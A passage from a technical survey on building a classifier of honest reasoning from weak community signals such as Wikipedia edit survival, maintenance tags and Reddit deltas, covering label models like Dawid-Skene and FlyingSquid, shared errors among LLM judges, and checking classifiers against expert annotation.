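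The collection from 2013 to 2015 predates this problem, but people could still have earned deltas in it with false stories. For comments that depend mainly on the writer's own experience, an engineer might leave the delta out of the training data, though this would also lose some honest testimony.

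## How long an edit survives

Edit survival measures how much of a Wikipedia edit remains after later editors have worked on the page. Anyone can change most pages, and the site keeps every version. Later editors judge a text by keeping, rewriting or removing it, often without giving a reason. They would probably delete a story from the writer's own life, though such a story can win a delta on r/ChangeMyView.

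### Counting words and measuring direction

The simpler of two common measures counts surviving words. For each edit, Tran, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?*, counted how many of the tokens it added (words or pieces of page markup) were still there seven revisions later. They call the result persistent token revisions. If an edit adds 40 words and 30 of them last, it scores 30. The researchers first merged consecutive edits by the same person, so that someone who saves a page five times in a row uses up only one of the seven revisions.

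Counting the added words that survive mixes quality with quantity. A 400-word addition that loses half its words scores 200, while a 20-word correction that everyone keeps scores 20. Edits that only delete text score 0. As a training label, the share of added words that survive would depend less on length.

Adler and de Alfaro (2007), in *A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia*, proposed a measure that also gives credit for deleting and rearranging text. It compares the page before the edit, the page after it, and a later version. An edit scores well if it moved the page towards its later state. Their scale runs from −1 to 1. Yardım, Kristof and colleagues (2018), in *Can Who-Edits-What Predict Edit Survival?*, use a version that runs from 0 to 1:

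quality = 0.5 + (distance from old version to later version − distance from new version to later version) ÷ (2 × size of the edit)

Distance here means the number of additions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one version into another. Suppose an edit of size 10 reduces the page's distance from a later revision from 10 to 2. The edit's quality is 0.5 + (10 − 2) ÷ 20 = 0.9. Quality ranges from 0 for an edit that later editors reverse entirely to 1 for one they keep entirely. Yardım and colleagues average it over the next ten revisions, or over all of them if there are fewer.

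When someone rewrites a passage, the score of the earlier edit depends on how distance is defined. Suppose one editor adds a 100-word paragraph and the next replaces it with 100 different words. If a replaced word counts as one change, the versions before and after the first edit are both 100 units from the final one, and the first edit scores 0.5. Adler and de Alfaro count a replaced word as half a change, which would raise the score to 0.75. They wanted authors to get some credit when others build on their work. That is reasonable for judging authors but doubtful for a classifier that learns from the text, since none of the first editor's words survived.

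Both measures usually depend on splitting text into words, which is a problem in Japanese because it has no spaces between words. *Cross-language Wikipedia Editing of Okinawa, Japan* (2015) notes this problem with WikiTrust, software based on Adler and de Alfaro's work. Its developers tested it on languages that have those spaces.

### Predicting survival without reading the edit

Yardım and colleagues computed edit quality for the French and Turkish Wikipedias. Most edits scored close to 0 or 1, and a majority scored high. Splitting the edits into good and bad therefore loses little detail, but a good label is weak evidence about any one edit because so many edits receive it.

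The researchers then tried to predict survival from only two facts, who made the edit and which article it changed. Their model estimates a skill for each editor and a difficulty for each article:

chance of survival = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(skill − difficulty + constant))

If an editor's skill plus the constant is 2, her edits have an 88 per cent chance of surviving on an article with a difficulty of 0, and a 27 per cent chance on one with a difficulty of 3. A fuller version of the model adds a term for how well the editor suits the article. On the Turkish Wikipedia, this term mainly separated popular culture, such as television series, from subjects like Isaac Newton and democracy. People who successfully edit one kind of article seem to do less well with the other.

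The researchers trained the fuller model on the first 90 per cent of edits and tested it on the rest. The table shows how well four methods identified edits with a quality below 0.5, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing scores roughly the proportion of edits that are bad.

| Method | Information used | French | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
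| Constant guess | None | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Editor's record | Editor | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Edit-survival model | Editor and article | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| ORES, Wikipedia's own classifier | Over 80 features, including the edit's content | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The edit-survival model performed almost as well as ORES without using the edit's text. Some of this is harmless, because skilled editors presumably write better text. But it means that much of the information in a survival label is about the author's standing and the kind of page, which a virtue classifier should not learn to recognise.

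Survival also depends on when someone made the edit. *TokTrack* (Flöck, Erdogan and Acosta, 2017) traced the some 13.5 billion words and symbols that editors had added to 5.3 million English Wikipedia articles by October 2016. About 57 per cent were still there at the end. The share that lasted at least 48 hours fell almost continuously from 2001 to 2007, then levelled off and rose slightly. In the 1,000 articles with the most revisions, it fell further and didn't recover to the same level. A sentence that survived in 2002 might have been removed in 2007, so an engineer should compare edits from the same period and from pages with similar traffic.

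The TokTrack dataset lists every deletion and reinsertion of each word, which makes it more precise than the usual method of finding reverts, which looks for revisions that exactly restore an earlier version of a page. The usual method marked 8.9 per cent of revisions as reverts. Flöck and colleagues found, by tracing words, that 14.8 per cent of revisions had fully undone another one. But the public archive they used leaves out pages that Wikipedia has deleted, so some of the clearest negative examples are missing.

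### What an encyclopedia keeps

Wikipedia's editors place notices called maintenance tags on articles with known faults. *Wiki-Reliability* (Wong, Redi and Saez-Trumper, 2021) lists the most common tags about reliability. These mark faults such as missing citations, unreliable sources, a lack of neutrality, and "original research", Wikipedia's term for claims or analysis that no published source supports. Text that avoids these faults should last longer, so survival is probably a sign of verifiable claims, a neutral tone and knowledge of the site's rules.

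Some of this overlaps with honest reasoning, but other honest habits have no place in an encyclopedia. Suppose the forecaster adds his careful 75 per cent forecast about the town bridge to the bridge's Wikipedia article. An editor would probably keep the statement that the deck was 80 per cent complete, with a footnote to the April report. She would delete his inference about a late steel delivery and his opinion, "I'd say 75 per cent". A classifier trained on this edit would learn to reward stating the evidence and penalise weighing it.

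An editor can write in an article that historians disagree about a date, provided she cites them, but not that she checked three books and still isn't sure. When she finds that an earlier estimate was wrong, she replaces the number, and any admission of the error is on a separate discussion page. A classifier trained on survival labels would therefore learn almost nothing about willingness to revise one's views, and might learn to give lower scores to the essays and blog posts where writers show it.

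The required tone is another confounder. Training on surviving edits could strengthen the preference that quality classifiers already have for Wikipedia's style.

### Pages nobody checks and pages everybody fights over

A hoax on an obscure page, like a forum comment without votes, may have had no readers who know the subject. The formula can make this worse, because it gives the hoax a quality close to 1 if the only later edit to the page is by a bot that repairs links. A window of 48 hours doesn't help on a page with one visitor a week, and a window of seven revisions might cover an hour on a busy page and ten years on a quiet one. An engineer could require that a person other than the author later changed the same paragraph, since that person probably read it.

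Sound text on a contested page may disappear because one side dislikes it. Yardım and colleagues looked up ten articles that an earlier study had named the most controversial on the French Wikipedia, including those on Jesus, the September 11 attacks and the nuclear power debate. Nine were among the most difficult 1 per cent by their model's estimate. The tenth, on Sigmund Freud, was slightly easier and had since become a "featured article", a status given to the best-written and most neutral pages. Difficulty can reflect high standards as well as quarrels, so the engineer can't tell from the difficulty estimate alone why an edit failed. Even so, an edit's survival on a difficult page is stronger evidence than its survival on a page where nearly every edit lasts.

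Deletion is also weaker evidence of a bad edit when the author has a good record. Adler and de Alfaro asked volunteers to judge contributions to the Italian Wikipedia that other editors had quickly undone. The volunteers were markedly more likely to judge a contribution bad if its author had a poor record than if its author had a good one. Some of the quickly deleted text by good authors was presumably removed because of reorganisation or disagreement, and would be a false negative in the training data.

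New editors have far more of their work reverted than established ones, but this may be fair. Tran and colleagues compared revert rates with ratings from coders who didn't know who had made each edit. One of the groups they studied had edited through Tor, a network that hides a user's internet address, despite Wikipedia's ban on it.

| Editors | Edits reverted | Edits that coders judged damaging |
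|---|---|---|
| Registered, with earlier edits | 5.5% | 7.3% |
| Registered, first edit | 35.2% | 35.4% |
| Not logged in | 30.3% | 27.9% |
| Using Tor | 41.1% | 29.9% |

For first edits, the revert rate and the coders' damage rate are almost equal. However, the revert rates are from 2007 to 2013, while the coders' sample extends to 2018. Equal totals also don't prove that editors reverted the right edits. The coders counted breaches of Wikipedia's style as damage, so both they and the editors would reject the work of a newcomer who reasons carefully but writes like an essayist. The match therefore doesn't show that the labels judge reasoning fairly.

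The gap for Tor users is larger. When editors gave a reason for undoing a Tor user's work, they cited something like using a proxy or not logging in 7.6 per cent of the time. That accounts for only part of the gap. Tor users also undid other people's edits unusually often, and fewer than a third of those reverts stood.

An edit can also survive because its author is persistent. Wikipedia forbids an editor to make more than three reverts on one page within 24 hours, but someone who returns every day can outlast a better-informed opponent who has less time. According to Flöck and colleagues, a small group of registered users wrote the vast majority of the text that lasted. A classifier trained on all surviving text would mostly learn how these people write. Capping the number of examples from each author would limit this.

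Bots are easier to deal with, because an engineer can exclude text from accounts that identify themselves as automated. Bots added a growing share of lasting text from mid-2007 until 2013. Flöck and colleagues think the later fall came when links between language editions, which bots had maintained, moved to a separate database.

### Trivial edits, guarded text and second accounts

Correcting a comma is one of the most reliable ways to get a high quality score, because the correction brings the page closer to every later version and nobody has a reason to reverse it. Adler and de Alfaro in effect multiply quality by the size of the edit, which stops small corrections from counting as much as new paragraphs but creates a different distortion.

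*Assessing the Quality of Wikipedia Pages Using Edit Longevity and Contributor Centrality* (Qin and Cunningham, 2012) describes an extreme case from the article on the Battle of Stirling Bridge, where an editor restored the page after an anonymous user had maliciously rewritten all of it. The restoration added no new words but accounted for about 92 per cent of the page's total contribution score. Several other pages with surprisingly high totals had been through edit wars, while some good but short articles by a few authors ranked near the bottom. Across 9,290 history articles, the totals broadly followed Wikipedia's own quality grades, so the measure has some use for assessing whole pages. For labelling text, an engineer should credit each word to the person who first added it and ignore restorations.

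An editor can also guard her text by watching the page and reversing every change. Her words then survive each window even though other people repeatedly tried to remove them. An engineer could use TokTrack's lists of deletions and reinsertions to find and drop any passage that survived only because its author kept putting it back.

Spare accounts make such manipulation easier. Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Pye (2008), in *Robust Content-Driven Reputation*, describe several attacks on Adler and de Alfaro's system. In one, a person wipes a page with a spare account and restores it with their main account, which gains reputation. In another, the main account adds dubious text and the spare accounts make further edits on top of it, so that the measurement window closes before a real reader removes the text and the removal doesn't count against the main account.

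The remedy caps how much reputation an author can gain. The method judges each edit against one earlier and one later version, and the edit can't raise its author's reputation above that of the lower-rated author of those two versions. A person whose accounts all have low reputations then can't raise them by editing from one account after another. But this protection depends on counting changes as useful only if they are consistent with versions by at least some high-reputation editors. That creates a conformity bias, because a correct edit that every established editor opposes counts as useless.

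This kind of manipulation probably didn't affect most past edits, since the editors weren't trying to raise a survival score. Adler and de Alfaro relied on this when they judged each edit by only the next three revisions. They advised against such a sharp cutoff on a live wiki, where editors could learn the rule and adapt to it.

### Maintenance tags as labels

A maintenance tag has an advantage over a deletion because it identifies the fault. To build the Wiki-Reliability dataset, Wong and colleagues searched English Wikipedia's history for ten tags. They took the first version of an article with a given tag as an example of the fault, and the next version without the tag as an example of the repair. They ignored revisions that other editors had reverted, so that vandals who added or removed tags wouldn't create false labels.

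The method produced about 476,000 pairs. Both versions in a pair come from the same article, so they share a topic. The method also avoids treating every untagged article as sound. The table shows six of the ten tags and how a virtue classifier might use them.

| Tag | Pairs | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Unreferenced | 389,966 | Citing evidence |
| One source | 25,085 | Citing varied evidence |
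| Original research | 19,360 | Risky, since it may penalise a writer's own reasoning |
| Unreliable sources | 7,147 | Choosing good evidence |
| Point of view | 5,214 | Treating opposing views fairly |
| Hoax | 1,398 | Detecting fabrication, though the text alone may not reveal it |

The first tag accounts for 82 per cent of all pairs, so a classifier trained on the whole set would mostly learn to detect whether a page has references. But the dataset's plain-text files omit footnote markers and reference lists, so they don't show the citations that led an editor to remove the tag. The engineer would have to recover those from the original pages.

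Predicting the tags is also hard. Wong and colleagues trained models on features such as the number of links, headings and references, but not the article text. Their best result was 62 per cent accuracy, for the hoax tag, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Most articles with that tag had fewer than two links to outside sites. They expected language models given the text to do better, and a simple model based on word counts gave promising early results.

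Some of the labels must be wrong. An editor may remove a tag without fixing the fault, or years of unrelated changes may separate the two versions. Wong and colleagues hadn't yet checked the pairs by hand. A tag on a whole article also doesn't identify the faulty sentences. For the point-of-view tag, an engineer could keep only the pairs in which a few sentences changed, and have trained readers check a sample. This would leave far fewer than 5,214 pairs, but each would show a biased passage beside a fairer version.

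## Combining several signals with a label model

None of the community signals is a good label for honest reasoning by itself, but they have different faults. Upvotes favour popular opinions, but popularity has no effect on whether a forecast comes true. Resolution scores depend partly on how events happen to turn out, which readers can't know when they vote. If two signals with unrelated faults both favour a kind of writing, their agreement is better evidence of its quality than either signal alone.

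A label model applies this idea to a large collection of texts. It estimates how reliable each weak label is from how often the labels agree, without access to the right answers, and merges them into one label for each text.

### The Dawid-Skene model

A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the classic label model in 1979 as a way to estimate the error rates of human observers. Their model gives each source of labels a confusion matrix, which lists the chance of each label for each true answer. If a text can only be careful or careless, this amounts to two numbers per source.

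Suppose half of all texts are careful and half are careless. Source A gives a positive label to 70 per cent of the careful texts and 40 per cent of the careless ones. Source B is stricter, giving a positive label to 60 per cent of the careful texts and 10 per cent of the careless ones.

| Positive label from | Careful texts with this result | Careless texts with this result | Chance that the text is careful |
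|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 91% |
| B only | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 75% |
| A only | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 44% |

A simple vote would treat the last two cases as identical ties.

In practice, the engineer doesn't know the confusion matrices, so the calculation starts with a rough guess at each text's label, such as the majority vote. It estimates the matrices from those guesses, uses the matrices to improve the guesses, and repeats both steps until the results barely change. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies this method to the labels that two language models gave to code comments, starting from 400 human annotations.

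The human annotations were important because two sources alone don't provide enough information. Two yes-or-no labels can combine in four ways, and the shares of texts with each combination add up to 1, so the data provide three independent numbers. But the model has five unknowns: two for each source and the share of texts that are careful. With three sources, both counts are seven.

A later model called GLAD gives each source a single level of ability and each text a level of difficulty. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends it when some items are harder to label than others, but notes that it assumes symmetric errors. That assumption would fit deltas poorly, since they miss many good arguments.

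### Data programming

Data programming extends the same approach to rules that an engineer writes. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2021) describe the usual procedure in *WRENCH*. The engineer writes small programs called labelling functions, each of which votes on some texts and abstains on the rest. A label model turns the votes into a probability for each text, and an ordinary classifier then learns from those probabilities. The classifier can also score texts on which every labelling function abstained.

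Snorkel is a well-known program for combining weak labels, and Hauptvogel and colleagues used it to combine their rules about chatbot answers. On one dataset of human preferences, a rule about length labelled 89 per cent of the pairs but was barely better than chance. A list of offensive words was right 60 per cent of the time but labelled only 1.3 per cent of the pairs.

Abstention is useful when a signal means something only if it is present. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, give the example of searching television news for interviews with Bernie Sanders. His name in the captions is strong evidence of an interview, but its absence is only weak evidence against one, because people don't repeat a guest's name throughout an interview. Similarly, a labelling function could vote "positive" for a comment that won a delta and abstain on the rest.

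### The three-label solution

Fu and colleagues also show that three labels are enough to calculate each one's reliability without the repeated guessing. Each label has a value of +1 or −1, and so does virtue, with +1 for careful texts. If +1 and −1 are equally common for both the label and virtue, the average of their product is their correlation. A label with a correlation of 0.4 is right 70 per cent of the time.

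The method assumes that errors are independent given the true label. Among careful texts, a mistake by one label must not make a mistake by another more or less likely, and the same must hold among careless texts. The average product of two labels then equals the product of their correlations with virtue:

average of (label 1 × label 2) = (correlation of label 1 with virtue) × (correlation of label 2 with virtue)

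Suppose the true correlations are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5. The engineer can't observe these, but can observe the average products of the three pairs, which are 0.12 for labels 1 and 2, 0.20 for labels 1 and 3, and 0.15 for labels 2 and 3. The reliability of label 1 is

√(0.12 × 0.20 ÷ 0.15) = √0.16 = 0.4

The formula works because the correlations of the other two labels cancel. The same calculation gives 0.3 and 0.5 for labels 2 and 3.

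The products would be the same if all three correlations were negative, so the engineer must also assume the labels are better than chance on average. With more than three labels, Fu and colleagues repeat the calculation for every suitable group of three and take the mean or median. Their program, FlyingSquid, estimated reliabilities 170 times faster on average than earlier methods.

With 10,000 texts, the estimate of 0.4 would have a standard error of only about 0.02.

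### When two labels share an error

Suppose labels 1 and 2 both favour long texts, which raises their average product from 0.12 to 0.22. The other two products stay the same.

| | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True correlation with virtue | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Estimate | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.37 |

The model overrates the two contaminated labels and ranks label 3, the clean one, last, even though it is the best of the three. More data wouldn't help because the error is systematic.

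The merged labels also become overconfident. Suppose labels 1 and 2 mark a text as careful and label 3 marks it as careless. If the length effect is equally strong for careful and careless texts, the true chance that this text is careful is 55 per cent, but the label model would put it at 79 per cent. A developer who kept every text above 70 per cent would wrongly keep this one.

Such mistakes can happen even when each label's accuracy is known. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example in which two of three annotators tend to make the same errors. A calculation that uses the correct accuracy for every annotator but assumes independence produces the opposite label from one that accounts for the shared errors.

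### Texts with only one signal

Community signals are also hard to combine with a label model because a text rarely has more than one of them. For example, forum posts don't have Brier scores, and Wikipedia edits don't receive deltas.

Comments on r/ChangeMyView can have both upvotes and deltas, and answers on Stack Exchange can have both upvotes and ticks. But the three-label solution needs all three pairs, and no text can have both a delta and a tick. Suppose the average product is 0.12 for upvotes and deltas, and 0.20 for upvotes and ticks. Any correlation between upvotes and virtue from 0.2 to 1 would fit both numbers. Even this range assumes that upvotes are equally reliable on both sites.

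The workaround is to train a separate classifier on each signal, such as Reddit votes, deltas and forecast scores, and have all of them score the same documents, say 100,000 web pages. Every page would then have a label from every classifier, and the engineer could fit a label model to those labels. The label model would estimate the reliability of each classifier, so a low estimate could mean either that the signal is poor or that its classifier doesn't work on ordinary web pages.

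This solves the problem of missing labels but probably creates shared errors. The classifiers would often start from the same pretrained language model, so they might misinterpret the same passages. Their training signals also share confounders, such as length. Since none of the classifiers can look up a source, a page of invented statistics could fool all of them.

No study cited here tests a set of classifiers trained on different community signals. The nearest evidence comes from panels of language models that judge the same items. Researchers summarise their shared errors as a number of effective votes:

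effective votes = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × average correlation between errors)

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, used 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which made the 21 votes equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. With an average correlation of 0.36, five classifiers would be equivalent to about two independent votes, and adding more could not raise that above 2.8.

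Other panels gave similar results. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that its panel was worth 2.18 effective votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.51 votes, and differences in model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors.

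Classifiers trained on different signals might share fewer errors than these general-purpose judges. But *SynthAVE*'s panel did better than any of its members, so a panel can be useful even when its judges share many errors.

### Mistaking polish for virtue

A label model estimates whatever its labels have in common, which may not be virtue. Suppose three labels each have a correlation of 0.5 with polish and 0.2 with virtue, and that polish and virtue are unrelated. The average product of each pair is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.29. The three-label formula then gives each label a reliability of √0.29, or about 0.54, although its true correlation with virtue is 0.2.

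Adding more labels of the same kind would make the merged score worse in one respect, because averaging would remove their individual errors but leave the shared preference. With a very large number of labels, the average would correlate at 0.93 with polish and 0.37 with virtue.

Shin and Sala (2026) prove a general version of this point in *VoirDire*. In their model, each judge's score is the sum of a part that reflects quality and a part that reflects a nuisance such as length. Different ways of dividing the scores into these parts can fit the data equally well, so even with unlimited scores, the engineer needs other information to tell which part reflects quality.

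*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) supplies that information partly through an assumption. It looks for several factors that the judges share, including confounders. One version assumes that the strongest factor is quality, because quality should affect the judges more widely than any confounder does. In the polish example, this rule would choose polish. When the assumption is doubtful, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to choose the factor.

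Their method can also help an engineer identify a confounder. When they applied it to judges' scores for peer reviews of machine-learning papers, one of the factors not treated as quality correlated with review length at 0.49.

### Reducing the effect of shared errors

An engineer who knows that labels 1 and 2 share an error can avoid using that pair in the calculation. Suppose a fourth label has a correlation of 0.35 with virtue and shares no errors with the other three. The engineer can then estimate label 1 from labels 1, 3 and 4. The average products are 0.20 for labels 1 and 3, 0.14 for labels 1 and 4, and 0.175 for labels 3 and 4, so the estimate is √(0.20 × 0.14 ÷ 0.175) = 0.4, which is correct. Labels 2, 3 and 4 give the correct value for label 2 in the same way. But if length affects all four labels, this method fails because every group of three shares an error.

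A cruder correction is to reduce the weight of related labels. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) groups language-model agents built on the same base model and scales down their votes so that the group counts as roughly one vote. An engineer building a virtue classifier might do the same with classifiers trained on Reddit votes and Stack Exchange votes.

Shin and Sala measure sensitivity to confounders by changing the length, formatting or order of the material while trying to keep its quality the same, then having the same judges score both versions. Changes in the scores show what the judges reward besides quality. The method then gives less weight to combinations of scores that change a lot. They tested it on 12 datasets with 11 to 20 judges. It beat the other methods on 11 of the datasets, by up to 5.3 percentage points on tasks with two possible answers.

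The Wikipedia-style rewrites by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz form pairs of this kind with their originals, so an engineer could use them to test whether signal classifiers prefer polished text. The approach corrects only for confounders that someone has thought to vary. If a careless rewrite removes an honest qualification, the method would wrongly treat a classifier's proper response to that loss as a fault. Shin and Sala still used some labelled examples to choose among types of rewrite and to set the strength of the correction.

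A small set of trusted labels, like the one Pan and colleagues used to correct unreliable feedback, can also reveal errors that are hidden when the labels agree. With 500 texts scored by trained readers, an engineer could measure a correlation of 0.4 to within about 0.08. That is enough to show that label 1 is worse than the model's estimate of 0.54 and that label 3 is better than its estimate of 0.37. The set should include careful dissent, careless agreement, polished texts with poor reasoning, and rough texts with good reasoning.

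The engineer can also fit a separate label model for each virtue. The models described so far mostly assume that a single hidden quality influences all the labels, but the community signals relate to different habits.

| Habit | Labels that bear on it most directly |
|---|---|
| Citing evidence | Wikipedia tags for missing sources, ratings of Community Notes |
| Matching confidence to evidence | Resolution scores |
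| Treating opposing views fairly | Wikipedia's point-of-view tag, deltas, bridging scores |
| Revising one's views | Explanations that accompany deltas |

Separate scores would prevent a well-referenced but one-sided page from getting a high overall mark for its references alone. However, only fairness has three kinds of label from different communities, which the three-label solution requires. A language model with a rubric could provide the missing labels, but would add its own errors.

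Each classifier should abstain when a page is very different from its training texts. A classifier trained on forecast rationales is of little use on an essay about a poem, and forcing it to vote would add an error that other classifiers might share. But abstaining also makes labels sparser, and in *WRENCH*, the results of different label models diverged more when labels were sparse. On a dataset of restaurant queries where the rules covered very few words, simple majority voting beat the more complex models.

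### Comparisons with simpler methods

Majority vote can be hard to beat. If three labels are right 70, 65 and 75 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78.5 per cent of the time. A label model given these accuracies would agree with the majority on every text, because no label is reliable enough to outweigh the other two. The best label would have to be right more than 81 per cent of the time to outweigh them.

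The label model's advantage here is that it distinguishes strong majorities from weak ones. It gives a text with three positive labels a 93 per cent chance of being careful, and a text for which only the best label is negative a 59 per cent chance. *WRENCH* reports that training on such probabilities usually worked better than training on yes-or-no labels.

*WRENCH* compared more than 120 combinations of methods on 22 datasets, and no method was consistently best. On the 14 classification datasets, majority vote and a label model called MeTaL had the best average results. Performance depended heavily on the quality of the rules. In detecting spam comments on YouTube, a classifier trained on majority votes was 98 per cent accurate, slightly better than one trained on the true labels. In classifying relations between chemicals and proteins, the best weakly supervised method reached 62 per cent,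 compared with 90 per cent for a classifier trained on true labels.

*Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) argued that researchers had exaggerated the benefits of weak labels. Many methods that supposedly needed no expert labels had used hundreds or thousands of them to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Without these labels, the methods did no better than the weak labels themselves. Training directly on the expert labels often worked better than using them for those purposes. On most of the text-classification tasks, training on ten correctly labeled examples per class was enough to beat one of the best weakly supervised methods.

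For a classifier with two classes, that would mean only 20 expert ratings. But most of those tasks were fairly easy, such as recognising the topic of a news story. In *Stronger Than You Think*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on harder tasks with more categories, rarer categories or specialised material. On two of these tasks, a model trained only on correct labels needed more than 1,000 examples to match one trained first on weak labels and then on correct ones.

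Their task of finding unfair clauses in online contracts is the closest to classifying honest reasoning, because it requires judgement and over 90 per cent of the sentences belong to one category. With 200 correct labels alone, the F1 score was 0.35. Adding weak labels merged by majority vote raised it to 0.58. More elaborate ways of combining the weak labels did no better than majority vote, with Dawid-Skene reaching 0.57, Snorkel 0.56 and FlyingSquid only 0.35.

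Label models help more when the sources differ greatly in quality. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues used 33 language-model judges and reward models to choose the best of 100 answers to questions in mathematics, science and other subjects (*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, 2025). Individual judges' success rates differed by up to 37.5 percentage points. The researchers discarded the worst judges and combined the rest with a label model, using correct answers for about 1 per cent of the data. This method chose a correct answer 87.7 per cent of the time, compared with 69.1 per cent for a simple average of ten leading reward models.

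That comparison involves different sets of judges. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues used the same judges for both methods, the label model's advantage was between 2.4 and 10.1 percentage points. Adding judges also helped less as their number grew, which the researchers attribute to shared biases on hard questions. The researchers then trained a 400-million-parameter model to reproduce the merged scores, and it kept about 98 per cent of the accuracy while using a tiny fraction of the computation.

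Zhao and colleagues' results show how much the choice of label model can matter. The table gives the percentage of items on which each method matched the reference labels. The last two columns are for two versions of their own method.

| Task | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred chatbot answers | 51.7 | 54.6 | 58.0 | 56.4 |
| Toxic comments | 69.1 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 74.9 |
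| Better of two answers | 70.1 | 55.1 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| Safer of two answers | 69.8 | 54.8 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| Preferred Reddit replies (SHP) | 62.6 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| Better of two summaries | 60.0 | 70.5 | 69.5 | 81.4 |

Dawid-Skene beat majority vote on three tasks and lost on the other three, twice by about 15 points. Modelling confounders helped on most tasks, but on the Reddit data one version of CARE did best and the other did worst. An engineer without reference labels couldn't have known which version to choose. The reference labels for the Reddit task are Reddit votes, with all the biases already described.

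## Checking the classifier against expert annotation

Several labels can agree closely and still measure polish rather than honest reasoning, so an engineer needs an outside check on what a virtue classifier has learned. The usual check is to compare its scores with trained readers' scores on texts outside its training data. No study cited here has done this for a classifier trained on community signals, but researchers have tested related classifiers using methods an engineer could copy.

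### Designing the study

The readers first need a codebook that defines each habit and describes what earns each score. For treating opposing views fairly, a top score might require stating an objection in a form its supporters would accept. Some habits are hard to reduce to rules. In psychology, integrative complexity measures how far a writer recognises and connects several perspectives on an issue. *The Language of Dialogue Is Complex* (2019) quotes experts who warn that simple rules for counting content can't capture it. The engineer should also publish the codebook. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reconstructed codebooks from published articles because most of the studies it replicated hadn't released theirs.

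The sample should cover the classifier's whole range of scores and several kinds of source. A random sample would contain few pages with extreme scores, so the engineer might draw 60 pages at random from each fifth of the scale. Pages with extreme scores are then more common in the sample than on the web, which raises the correlation between the classifier's scores and the experts' scores. Weighting each page by how common its score is on the web corrects this.

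Expert annotators shouldn't see votes, authors' names or the classifier's score. In *Rolling With Resistance* (2026), a study of chatbot counsellors, the researchers also hid which version of the system had produced each reply, and released the answer key only after the coders had finished.

Several trained readers should score each text independently. In *Toward LLM-Supported Automated Assessment of Critical Thinking Subskills* (2025), four coders trained for 90 minutes before scoring essays. The researchers set a minimum Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60 in advance, and the coders reached it in the second round. Alpha resembles Cohen's kappa but works with any number of readers.

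The final measurement of agreement between readers should use new texts, because readers will agree about texts they have already discussed. For *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), two coders compared their labels on 40 conversational turns, revised the codebook, and then independently coded a new sample. The engineer should compare the readers' scores with the classifier's only after this final measurement.

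### Intellectual humility on Reddit

In *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse*, D'Alonzo, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed many of these steps. They adapted a codebook for religious discussions to politics, with separate labels for signs of humility and of arrogance. Three students then coded 350 comments from eight political forums on Reddit, with two students coding each comment. They discussed the first 50 together, then coded the rest independently in batches of up to 100. After each batch, they measured their agreement, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions.

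| Label | Sign of | Comments | Kappa, first phase | Kappa, third phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a personal opinion without contempt | Humility | 54 | 0.37 | 0.87 |
| Engages respectfully with other views | Humility | 11 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Recognises limits of own knowledge | Humility | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Seeks new information | Humility | 18 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Polarising or tribal language | Arrogance | 21 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
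| Condescension | Arrogance | 23 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Closed-minded absolutism | Arrogance | 16 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The average kappa in the third phase was 0.63, but some of the figures are fragile. The perfect agreement about limits of knowledge can depend on only a few cases, since just eight comments in the whole dataset have that label. The most common label, stating a personal opinion, accounts for 54 of the 91 humility labels and is also the least demanding. D'Alonzo and colleagues counted first-person language as a sign of it to make labelling more objective. This cue is easy to spot, but a person can write "I think" without any humility.

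The researchers dropped five labels that each appeared in fewer than 1 per cent of comments. One was reconsidering a belief in light of new evidence, so the study doesn't test whether a classifier can recognise willingness to revise one's views. They had also left out a label for unsupported claims, which they considered too subjective for political debate.

All three students then reviewed every comment and agreed on final labels. A comment counted as humble if it had more humility labels than arrogance labels, arrogant if it had more arrogance labels, and neutral if it had neither. The researchers split the few tied comments into parts, which brought the total to 359. The coding took at least 40 hours.

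The classifier is GPT-4.1 with the codebook's definitions in its prompt. It was not trained on votes or the students' labels. In the table, precision is the share of the labels it assigned that were correct, and recall is the share of the labels it should have assigned that it did assign.

| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humble | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Neutral | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
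| Arrogant | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

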